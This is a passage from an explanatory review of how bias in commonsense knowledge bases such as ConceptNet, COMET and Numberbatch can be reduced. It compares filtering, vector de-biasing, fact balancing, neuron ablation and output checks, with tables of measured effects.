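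The remaining disagreement is about where to keep stereotypes. Many programs turn a graph into vectors or training sentences and could lose the mark showing that a belief is a stereotype, so it is probably safer to leave such beliefs out of the main graph and put them in a separate collection. Each entry would still need its own mark. StereoKG is already a separate collection, but merging its triples into ConceptNet would add thousands of unmarked claims about Muslims, atheists and the French.

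## Where can the bias be stopped, and at what cost?

Developers can stop bias from a knowledge base when a contributor writes an entry, while the entry is stored, when a program looks it up or turns it into vectors, inside the trained model, or just before a user sees the answer. An early fix protects every program that uses the knowledge base, but it can remove only the bias that comes from there. A late fix also catches bias the language model learned elsewhere, but developers have to rebuild it for each system.

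### Asking more of contributors

Demartini, who ran the experiment about Catalonia, suggests asking contributors for evidence and recording their demographic backgrounds. Kraft and Usbeck add that developers should publish documentation with each graph, covering who wrote the entries, how the developers selected them and what the limitations are. They also favour recruiting contributors from underrepresented groups, for instance through organised editing events. These recommendations come without measurements of how much prejudice any of them would prevent.

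Asking for evidence works better for political questions than for common sense. A contributor can cite a constitution to answer a question about Catalonia, but few people could produce a source for the statement that a dog has a tail. A project could ask for evidence only for statements about people. A joke would then not be enough to support the statement that lawyers are dishonest. But contributors would also need evidence that nurses work in hospitals, and many volunteers would probably give up.

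A cheaper check, which Kraft and Usbeck also recommend, is to ask several people from different backgrounds whether they agree with a statement. This would probably have kept out the entry about the grandmother and her annoying prayer emails, but it would do much less against a stereotype that most of the people asked believe.

Documentation helps developers decide whether to use a resource at all, though it does not remove any bias. Its drawbacks are small, apart from the risk to privacy if a project published each volunteer's religion or ethnicity. Publishing a summary for the whole project instead would avoid that risk. It is too late to gather this information for the existing collections. Nobody can easily question the volunteers who typed sentences into Open Mind Common Sense two decades ago, and the people whose web text went into GenericsKB never knew they were contributing.

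### Deleting entries by hand

In 2017, ConceptNet's developers announced that version 5.5.5 filtered out some harmful assertions from "disruptive or confused" volunteers. Earlier filters had caught some of these entries until a change in how the graph represents terms broke those filters.

The 2021 audit used version 5.7, released two years after that clean-up, and still found the entries about grandmothers and about churches and brainwashing. Deleting entries by hand takes little effort and loses almost no useful knowledge, but it removes only what someone notices, and someone has to check at every release that the deletions still work.

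### Deleting entries by classifier

Mehrabi and colleagues ran COMET's ConceptNet training triples through the sentiment and regard classifiers, dropped those marked positive or negative, and trained a new COMET on the rest with the same settings. Then they scored the original and new models' statements about the 329 target words. Crowd workers also judged about 1,000 statements from each model, with three workers per statement.

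| Measure | COMET | COMET after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral by sentiment | 62.6% | 63.2% |
| Neutral by regard | 78.2% | 78.6% |
| Neutral according to people | 55.8% | 60.5% |
| Valid common sense according to people | 55.8% | 49.9% |
| Variance between groups in share neutral by sentiment | 33.4 | 32.3 |
| Variance between groups in share neutral by regard | 63.2 | 56.7 |

Filtering barely changed the classifier scores. The sentiment classifier marked 37.4% of the original model's statements as positive or negative and 36.8% of the new model's, a drop of about one flagged statement in 60. The drop was about one in 55 with the regard classifier. The share of statements that people considered biased fell more, from 44.2% to 39.5%, or by about a tenth.

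Such a small change suggests that most of the polarity in COMET's output does not come from polarized triples. Both classifiers label about 95% of ConceptNet's statements about the target groups as neutral, a far higher share than in COMET's output. Filtering should have raised the neutral share of the training triples to 100% by the same standard, but the gap between the triples and COMET's output remained.

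The classifiers' misses don't explain this very well. They miss a good deal of prejudice, but they score a missed triple as neutral and would normally score COMET's copy of it as neutral too. This argument isn't conclusive, because a missed triple might still push the model towards harsher wording. The more likely sources are GPT's pretraining and the audit's requirement of ten answers for every relation, even when there was nothing sensible to say.

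The human ratings may have improved more because they covered only the model's top answers for three relations, and those answers could be closer to the training triples. With about 1,000 statements per model, a gap of 4.7 percentage points is roughly two standard errors, so the gap is probably real but its size is uncertain.

The loss of quality is harder to explain, as the results for each category show.

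| Category | Neutral, before | Neutral, after | Valid, before | Valid, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | 55.7% | 60.2% | 41.0% | 30.1% |
| Religion | 43.5% | 51.8% | 55.5% | 45.4% |
| Gender | 56.4% | 58.9% | 63.9% | 60.3% |
| Profession | 57.0% | 62.2% | 72.7% | 73.0% |

Nearly half the target words are origins, so statements about origins account for roughly nine tenths of the overall fall in quality. Quality fell most for origins and least for professions, although the classifiers flag the smallest share of ConceptNet's statements about origins and the largest share about professions. If the fall came from discarding useful facts about the groups, the opposite pattern would be expected. Mehrabi and colleagues give only one result for each model, so ordinary variation between training runs may account for part of the loss.

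The figures for religion depend on about a dozen words and are the least reliable. Still, the variance in neutral sentiment between religious terms rose from 69 to 104, so by that measure the filtered model treated religions less evenly than the original.

Whatever its effect on quality, a filter with low precision discards harmless knowledge, and the audit's raters had disagreed with most of regard's flags in ConceptNet. The filter would remove the link between "female" and "cervical cancer", and probably an entry about firefighters saving lives. The description of the experiment also suggests that the filter covered all the training triples, not just those about people, in which case it would have removed plain facts such as that war causes death. But it would keep the invented entry (lady, UsedFor, cooking), because nothing in it sounds good or bad.

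The flags may be more useful for choosing which statements people review. In ConceptNet, the two classifiers together flag at most about 8,200 statements about the target groups. If three people each spent ten seconds on every statement, the review would take a total of about 68 hours and cost around $750 at the $11 an hour that Mehrabi and colleagues paid their raters. Reviewers could keep the medical facts and delete the insults. They still wouldn't see the prejudices that both classifiers miss, and deleting the insults wouldn't change what the model learned in pretraining.

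### Removing prejudice from vectors

Developers who use ConceptNet through Numberbatch, its ready-made set of word vectors, already get a partial remedy. ConceptNet's developers added a de-biasing step in April 2017, according to their tutorial from that year, *How to make a racist AI without really trying*. They adapted the step from *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016), which found gender stereotypes in vectors learned from Google News articles.

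In outline, the original method finds the direction in which the vectors for female words differ from those for male words. It then subtracts from another word's vector the part that lies along this direction:

$$v'=v-(v\cdot d)\,d$$

Here $v$ is the word's vector, $d$ is the gender direction, scaled to length 1, and $v\cdot d$ measures how far the word leans in that direction. Suppose vectors had only two dimensions, with gender as the first. "Nurse" at (0.6, 0.8) would move to (0, 0.8) and lean towards neither women nor men. Words that are about gender by definition, such as "mother", have to keep their gender component.

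Numberbatch extends the idea to several forms of prejudice at once. ConceptNet's code for testing the vectors uses word lists for gender, ethnicity and belief, but apparently not for professions. The step could therefore weaken a connection between "muslim" and "terrorism", but it probably leaves "lawyer" about as close to "dishonest" as it was after retrofitting. It also doesn't change the triples, so it doesn't help programs that look up paths in the graph.

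Luminoso, the company that hosted the work, says the main target is prejudice that enters the vectors from web text rather than from ConceptNet's contributors. For example, so much of the web is pornography that ordinary words for people pick up misogynistic associations.

#### Do the vectors treat groups more evenly?

The tutorial first demonstrates the problem by training a simple classifier to distinguish positive from negative words using GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors learned from web pages. The classifier scores "Let's go get Italian food" at 2.04 and the same sentence about Mexican food at 0.39. It scores "My name is Emily" at 2.23 and "My name is Shaniqua" at -0.47.

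The tutorial measures this by comparing the scores of typically white, Black, Hispanic and Muslim names. It reports an F-value, the ratio of variation between the groups to variation within them, which would be about 1 if the groups did not really differ.

| Vectors | F-value | Accuracy on positive and negative words |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 15.6 | 94.3% |
| GloVe | 13.0 | 95.0% |
| Numberbatch | 3.8 | 97.5% |

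The tutorial concludes that "There is no trade-off" between fairness and accuracy, though it admits that it has not solved the problem entirely. But besides being de-biased, Numberbatch combines the other two with ConceptNet, which could explain its higher accuracy. Comparing Numberbatch with and without the de-biasing step would show whether the step reduces accuracy. The tutorial also presents its list of names as a check on bias, but later researchers describe it as the list the developers used for de-biasing. If they are right, the test measures success on names the step had already adjusted.

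An independent test also favoured Numberbatch. Sweeney and Najafian (2019), in *A Transparent Framework for Evaluating Unintended Demographic Bias in Word Embeddings*, trained a similar classifier and had it estimate how likely each nationality or religion was to be a negative word. They converted the estimates into shares that add up to 1 and measured how far these were from equal:

$$\text{RNSB}=\sum_{i=1}^{t}P_i\log(t\,P_i)$$

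$P_i$ is the share of group $i$, and $t$ is the number of groups. With natural logarithms, three religions with shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 would give a score of about 0.06. Equal shares would give zero.

| Vectors | Nationality | Religion |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.6225 | 0.3692 |
| word2vec | 0.1945 | 0.1026 |
| Numberbatch | 0.0102 | 0.0291 |

Numberbatch is about 19 times as even as word2vec for nationalities, but only three and a half times as even for religions. Sweeney and Najafian attribute this evenness to its mixture of sources, but their comparison can't separate that effect from the effect of de-biasing. The score also measures only differences between groups, so vectors that placed every religion equally close to "evil" would score a perfect zero.

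#### A gap in recognising names

Equal treatment on one task doesn't carry over to every other task. In *Assessing Demographic Bias in Named Entity Recognition*, Mishra, He and Belli (2020) trained the same type of name tagger on different word vectors, including GloVe and the 2019 version of Numberbatch, and tested whether it recognised 123 first names as people. They put the names into templates, such as one in which one person tells another that a third can pay with cash.

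| Typical names of | GloVe | Numberbatch |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 89.3% | 70.4% |
| Black men | 90.2% | 84.1% |
| Hispanic women | 87.4% | 84.5% |
| Hispanic men | 79.4% | 88.0% |
| Muslim women | 90.7% | 85.4% |
| Muslim men | 93.5% | 77.9% |
| White women | 96.8% | 96.3% |
| White men | 97.0% | 96.4% |

With Numberbatch, the tagger missed nearly 30% of mentions of Black women and fewer than 4% of mentions of white men. Part of the reason is that Numberbatch had no vector for seven of the names. Five of these, including Lakisha and Latisha, were among the 16 names typical of Black women. The tagger recognised names without vectors 46.6% of the time. If that rate applied to the five missing names, it must have recognised the other eleven about 81% of the time. Missing vectors would then explain roughly two fifths of the gap with white men.

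The tagger's training data probably explains some of the rest, since it consists of news stories from 1996 in which white and male names dominate. Vectors built from a word's letters gave more even results. They have no fixed vocabulary, so an unfamiliar name is less of a problem. The harm here is closer to erasure than to insult, and removing an ethnic direction from the vectors was unlikely to fix it.

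Kraft and Usbeck also relay a more basic criticism of the method. Subtracting a direction lowers the score on any test that measures the same direction, but the bias may survive in other forms. "Nurse" and "receptionist" can remain close together even when neither leans towards "woman" any more, and a program can learn to treat them alike. ConceptNet's announcement of the 2019 vectors says "you are very right" to anyone who objects that algorithmic de-biasing is insufficient. For developers who need word vectors anyway, Numberbatch still looks like a better default than word2vec or GloVe, provided they check its coverage of names.

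### Adding facts to balance a graph

Developers can also add missing entries to a knowledge base instead of removing existing ones. In a 2021 experiment that Kraft and Usbeck describe, Radstok and colleagues took two small encyclopaedic graphs in which men outnumbered women. They added real women from Wikidata and DBpedia until the five most common occupations had equal numbers of men and women, and trained models to predict missing links.

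The models predicted more women than before, but the gap between the share of women in the data and in the predictions grew, so the models became less accurate and less fair by that measure. The method also cannot add enough real women where there are few or none, as with American presidents.

Du and colleagues (2022) got around the shortage by adding invented women to part of Freebase, another encyclopaedic graph. This reduced bias for some occupations but not others. Removing facts worked better. They estimated how much each triple contributed to the bias and deleted the most influential ones, which reduced the bias more than deleting triples at random. Removing data also helped with the relation extraction system that Gaut and colleagues tested for gender bias. According to Kraft and Usbeck, balancing the training data by dropping examples was the only one of three remedies that reduced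 the bias without hurting performance.

None of these experiments used a commonsense knowledge base, and it isn't obvious what balance would mean in one. A developer could add a link between "lawyer" and "honest" to offset the one between "lawyer" and "dishonest", but the graph would then hold two unsupported claims about lawyers. Du and colleagues' way of choosing deletions looks more promising. Applied to COMET, it would identify the triples that cause the model to generate hostile statements about Muslims, whatever their polarity, and it might keep the entry about cervical cancer. However, estimating the influence of each triple takes much more computation than running two classifiers, and if pretraining is the main source of the bias, there may be few influential triples.

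### Skipping entries at lookup

A system that looks up entries for each question can ignore some of them without changing the graph. The bluntest rule would skip every triple that names a group. Based on the sentiment classifier's results for ConceptNet, this rule would skip about 21 unflagged entries for every flagged one. It would also remove the most useful links for a question about where lawyers work.

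The loss in benchmark accuracy would probably still be small. KagNet's entire graph added little to its accuracy, so skipping part of the graph should rarely lower accuracy more than having no graph. But a small average loss can hide larger losses on some questions. Accuracy would be most likely to fall on questions about people, which a developer who wants to treat groups fairly has good reason to care about.

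Re-ranking is gentler. In the invented example of the lawyer and the baker, the direct path from "dishonest" to "lawyer" scored 0.5, above KagNet's cut-off of 0.15. If a classifier flagged the link and the system cut its confidence to a quarter, the path's score would fall to 0.125, below the cut-off. A longer path joining the same terms could still get through, and KagNet keeps weak paths when it has few to choose from.

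The rule could also be to ignore flagged entries only when the text leaves the answer open, since retrieved stereotypes did most of their damage in those cases. But the system would first have to recognise such cases, which biased systems do badly. In retrieval from text, rewriting retrieved stereotypes as neutral summaries reduced bias in all four models tested, which is somewhat encouraging. No rule applied at retrieval helps with COMET or Numberbatch, because they don't look anything up.

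### Changing the model

Once a language model has been trained on the triples, developers have to change the model itself. The simplest way is to retrain it on cleaner data, but the filtering experiment shows that this may achieve little. Preference training with DPO only slightly reduced the effect of retrieved stereotypes in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

In *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers*, Voria, Openja and colleagues (2026) tried a more targeted approach. Earlier researchers had found that a few of BERT's neurons, the small computing units that make up the model, strongly influence whether it recalls a particular fact, such as the capital of Ireland. Voria and colleagues asked whether stereotypes work the same way.

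The researchers used a language model to turn the stereotyped sentences in CrowS-Pairs into 1,018 triples, such as (young people, lack, work ethic), and checked the results. For each triple, they generated ten sentences with the group left blank, such as one in which some group is "often accused of lacking work ethic". They then estimated how much each neuron contributed to filling the blank with the expected group, and kept the neurons that mattered across the different wordings. In four versions of BERT, they found an average of only one to three such neurons per stereotype.

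Next, they switched off the neurons for one type of bias at a time, usually 10 to 20 of them, and measured perplexity, which rises as a model becomes less confident in the expected word. Perplexity rose sharply for the targeted stereotypes, especially those about race, but it also rose for the control sentences. In one version of BERT, the reported ratio was 1.93 for the targeted stereotypes and 1.30 for the controls. In another, the ratios were 2.34 and 2.03, so the effect there doesn't look very selective.

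The controls were stereotypes from other types of bias, so the comparison can't show whether ordinary knowledge survived, and damage to the controls isn't necessarily unwelcome. Higher perplexity shows only that the model became less sure of the stereotyped group, not that it turned to a fairer answer. The sentence about work ethic reports an accusation that people really make, so a model that can no longer complete it may have lost the ability to recognise the stereotype as well as the tendency to repeat it.

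Voria and colleagues looked for other damage in five software engineering tasks, such as detecting rude comments. They say that accuracy stayed within 2 to 3%, but their averages show a fall of 0.23 in accuracy for sentiment and 0.20 for tone, on a scale from 0 to 1. These averages combine two kinds of model. The version without training for the task lost 0.46 on sentiment, while the version trained for it lost nothing. A developer who trains BERT for a specific job may therefore lose almost no accuracy, but one who uses the model as it comes could lose a great deal.

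The whole study took about 26 hours of computing on graphics processors, so developers could try the method with modest resources. ConceptNet's hostile triples already have the right form, so a developer could write sentences for each one and look for the neurons associated with it. COMET would be harder than BERT because it generates text from left to right instead of filling in blanks, and Voria and colleagues say the method would need adapting for such models.

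### Checking the answer and declining to guess

A check on the output can catch a prejudiced statement whatever its source, which matters if most of COMET's bias comes from pretraining. But such statements are hard to recognise. Mehrabi and colleagues compared the classifiers' labels with people's judgements of COMET's statements, and their figures show how well those classifiers would work as a final check.

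| Labels | Agreement with people, COMET | Agreement with people, filtered COMET |
|---|---|---|
| Regard | 71.6% | 72.8% |
| Sentiment | 59.2% | 54.7% |
| Calling everything neutral | 55.8% | 60.5% |

The last row follows from the share of statements that people considered neutral. Regard is clearly better than no check, but it would still misclassify more than a quarter of the statements. Sentiment hardly improves on calling everything neutral, and for the filtered model it does worse. The newer stereotype detectors might do better, but with many false alarms.

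ConceptNet's tutorial suggests some simpler repairs for programs that score sentiment. A developer can train the program to treat names and groups as having no sentiment, or have a person review the inferred scores and set the bad ones to zero. The tutorial describes the extra reading as partly a benefit, because someone has to look at how the data affects the results. Manual review would also work for COMET's statements about a few hundred groups, but not for a system that continually writes new sentences.

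A question-answering system can also decline to answer when the evidence is too weak. Suppose it answers only if the best option scores at least 0.5 more than the next. In the invented example, the lawyer led the baker by 1.4 to 1.1 when the text gave no reason to prefer either, so the system would answer "not enough information". After the baker confessed, the baker led by 3.1 to 0.9, so the system would choose the baker. However, it would also decline some close questions that it would have answered correctly, and benchmarks such as CommonsenseQA give no credit for declining.

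A stricter version would answer each question twice, once with the entries about groups and once without, and decline to answer if the two results differed. In the ambiguous case, the language model rated the two people equally and only the graph made the lawyer the likelier answer, so the system would decline. This doubles the computation. It also works only against prejudice in the graph, because a language model that is itself biased against lawyers would give the same answer both times.

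ConceptNet advises users of its vectors to test the finished system's outputs for harmful effects, no matter how fair its components are. The table lists what each point of intervention offers.

| Point | What it can fix | What it misses | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | One person's jokes and grievances, in future knowledge bases | Widely shared stereotypes; everything already collected | Weak: recommendations without measured effects |
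| Stored entries, by hand | Known insults, with almost no loss of knowledge | Anything nobody notices; deletions can fail in later releases | Weak: ConceptNet's own history |
| Stored entries, by classifier | Openly positive or negative triples | Stereotypes in neutral words; pretraining | Moderate: one direct experiment, with a small benefit and an apparent loss of quality |
| Vectors | Uneven associations for gender, ethnicity and belief | Probably professions; missing names; the triples themselves | Moderate: several tests, none of which isolates the de-biasing step |
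| Balancing facts | Shortages of entries about a group | Roles with nobody to add; hostile generics | Weak: mixed results, all from other kinds of graph or text |
| Lookup | Hostile links in systems that search the graph | Knowledge models and vectors; the language model's own bias | Indirect: inferred from KagNet's design and from text retrieval |
| Model | Stereotypes from any source, including pretraining | Possibly ordinary knowledge, which the controls did not cover | Moderate for BERT, weak for COMET |
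| Output | Prejudiced statements and guesses from any source | Whatever the detector fails to recognise | Indirect: classifiers' agreement with people on COMET's statements |
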